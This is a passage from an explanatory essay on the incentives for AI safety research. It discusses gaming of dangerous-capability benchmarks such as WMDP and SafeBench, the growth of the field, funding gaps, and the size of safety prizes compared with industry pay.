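The reply is strongest for biological weapons, where companies gain almost nothing by raising the score and have good reason to lower it. Developers can also use WMDP to test whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. The reply is weaker for programming, where a high score that would worry a regulator may also attract customers and investors. Private tests only partly answer the objection, because smaller developers may lack them and a well-known public benchmark gives every company the same target.

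SafeBench normally required entrants to publish their code and data, but its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, reserved the right to decide case by case whether to require this for benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. Withholding a benchmark's questions makes it harder to train on them, but developers can still pursue the ability the questions measure, and outsiders have more difficulty checking the test.

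### Are the rewards growing?

Interest in safety work has grown faster than the evidence that it is rewarded. Many more people want to enter the field, as shown by a roughly twentyfold rise in applications to MATS, the mentoring programme. But MATS admits only a small share of applicants, which suggests that places have not kept up.

The academic status of safety research has probably improved. Transformer reports that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, but that computer science departments now take safety research more seriously. Money is a bigger obstacle. The average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment. Most independent safety organisations therefore depend on donors who already worry about the risks.

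Governments have begun to offer alternatives to prizes, such as the grants the UK AI Security Institute gives outside researchers through its Alignment Project. Such grants work better than prizes for problems that can't be scored, because they pay people before there is a result and let reviewers judge the plan.

Safety prizes are small compared with industry pay. SafeBench and the Inverse Scaling Prize each offered $250,000, but the Inverse Scaling Prize paid out less than a quarter of it, while SafeBench paid out all of it. A $100 million pay package of the kind reported at Meta is 400 times the size of either prize pool. A $50,000 prize split among a team of ten comes to $5,000 each, which is a welcome bonus for people who already wanted to do the work but too little to justify turning down a job.
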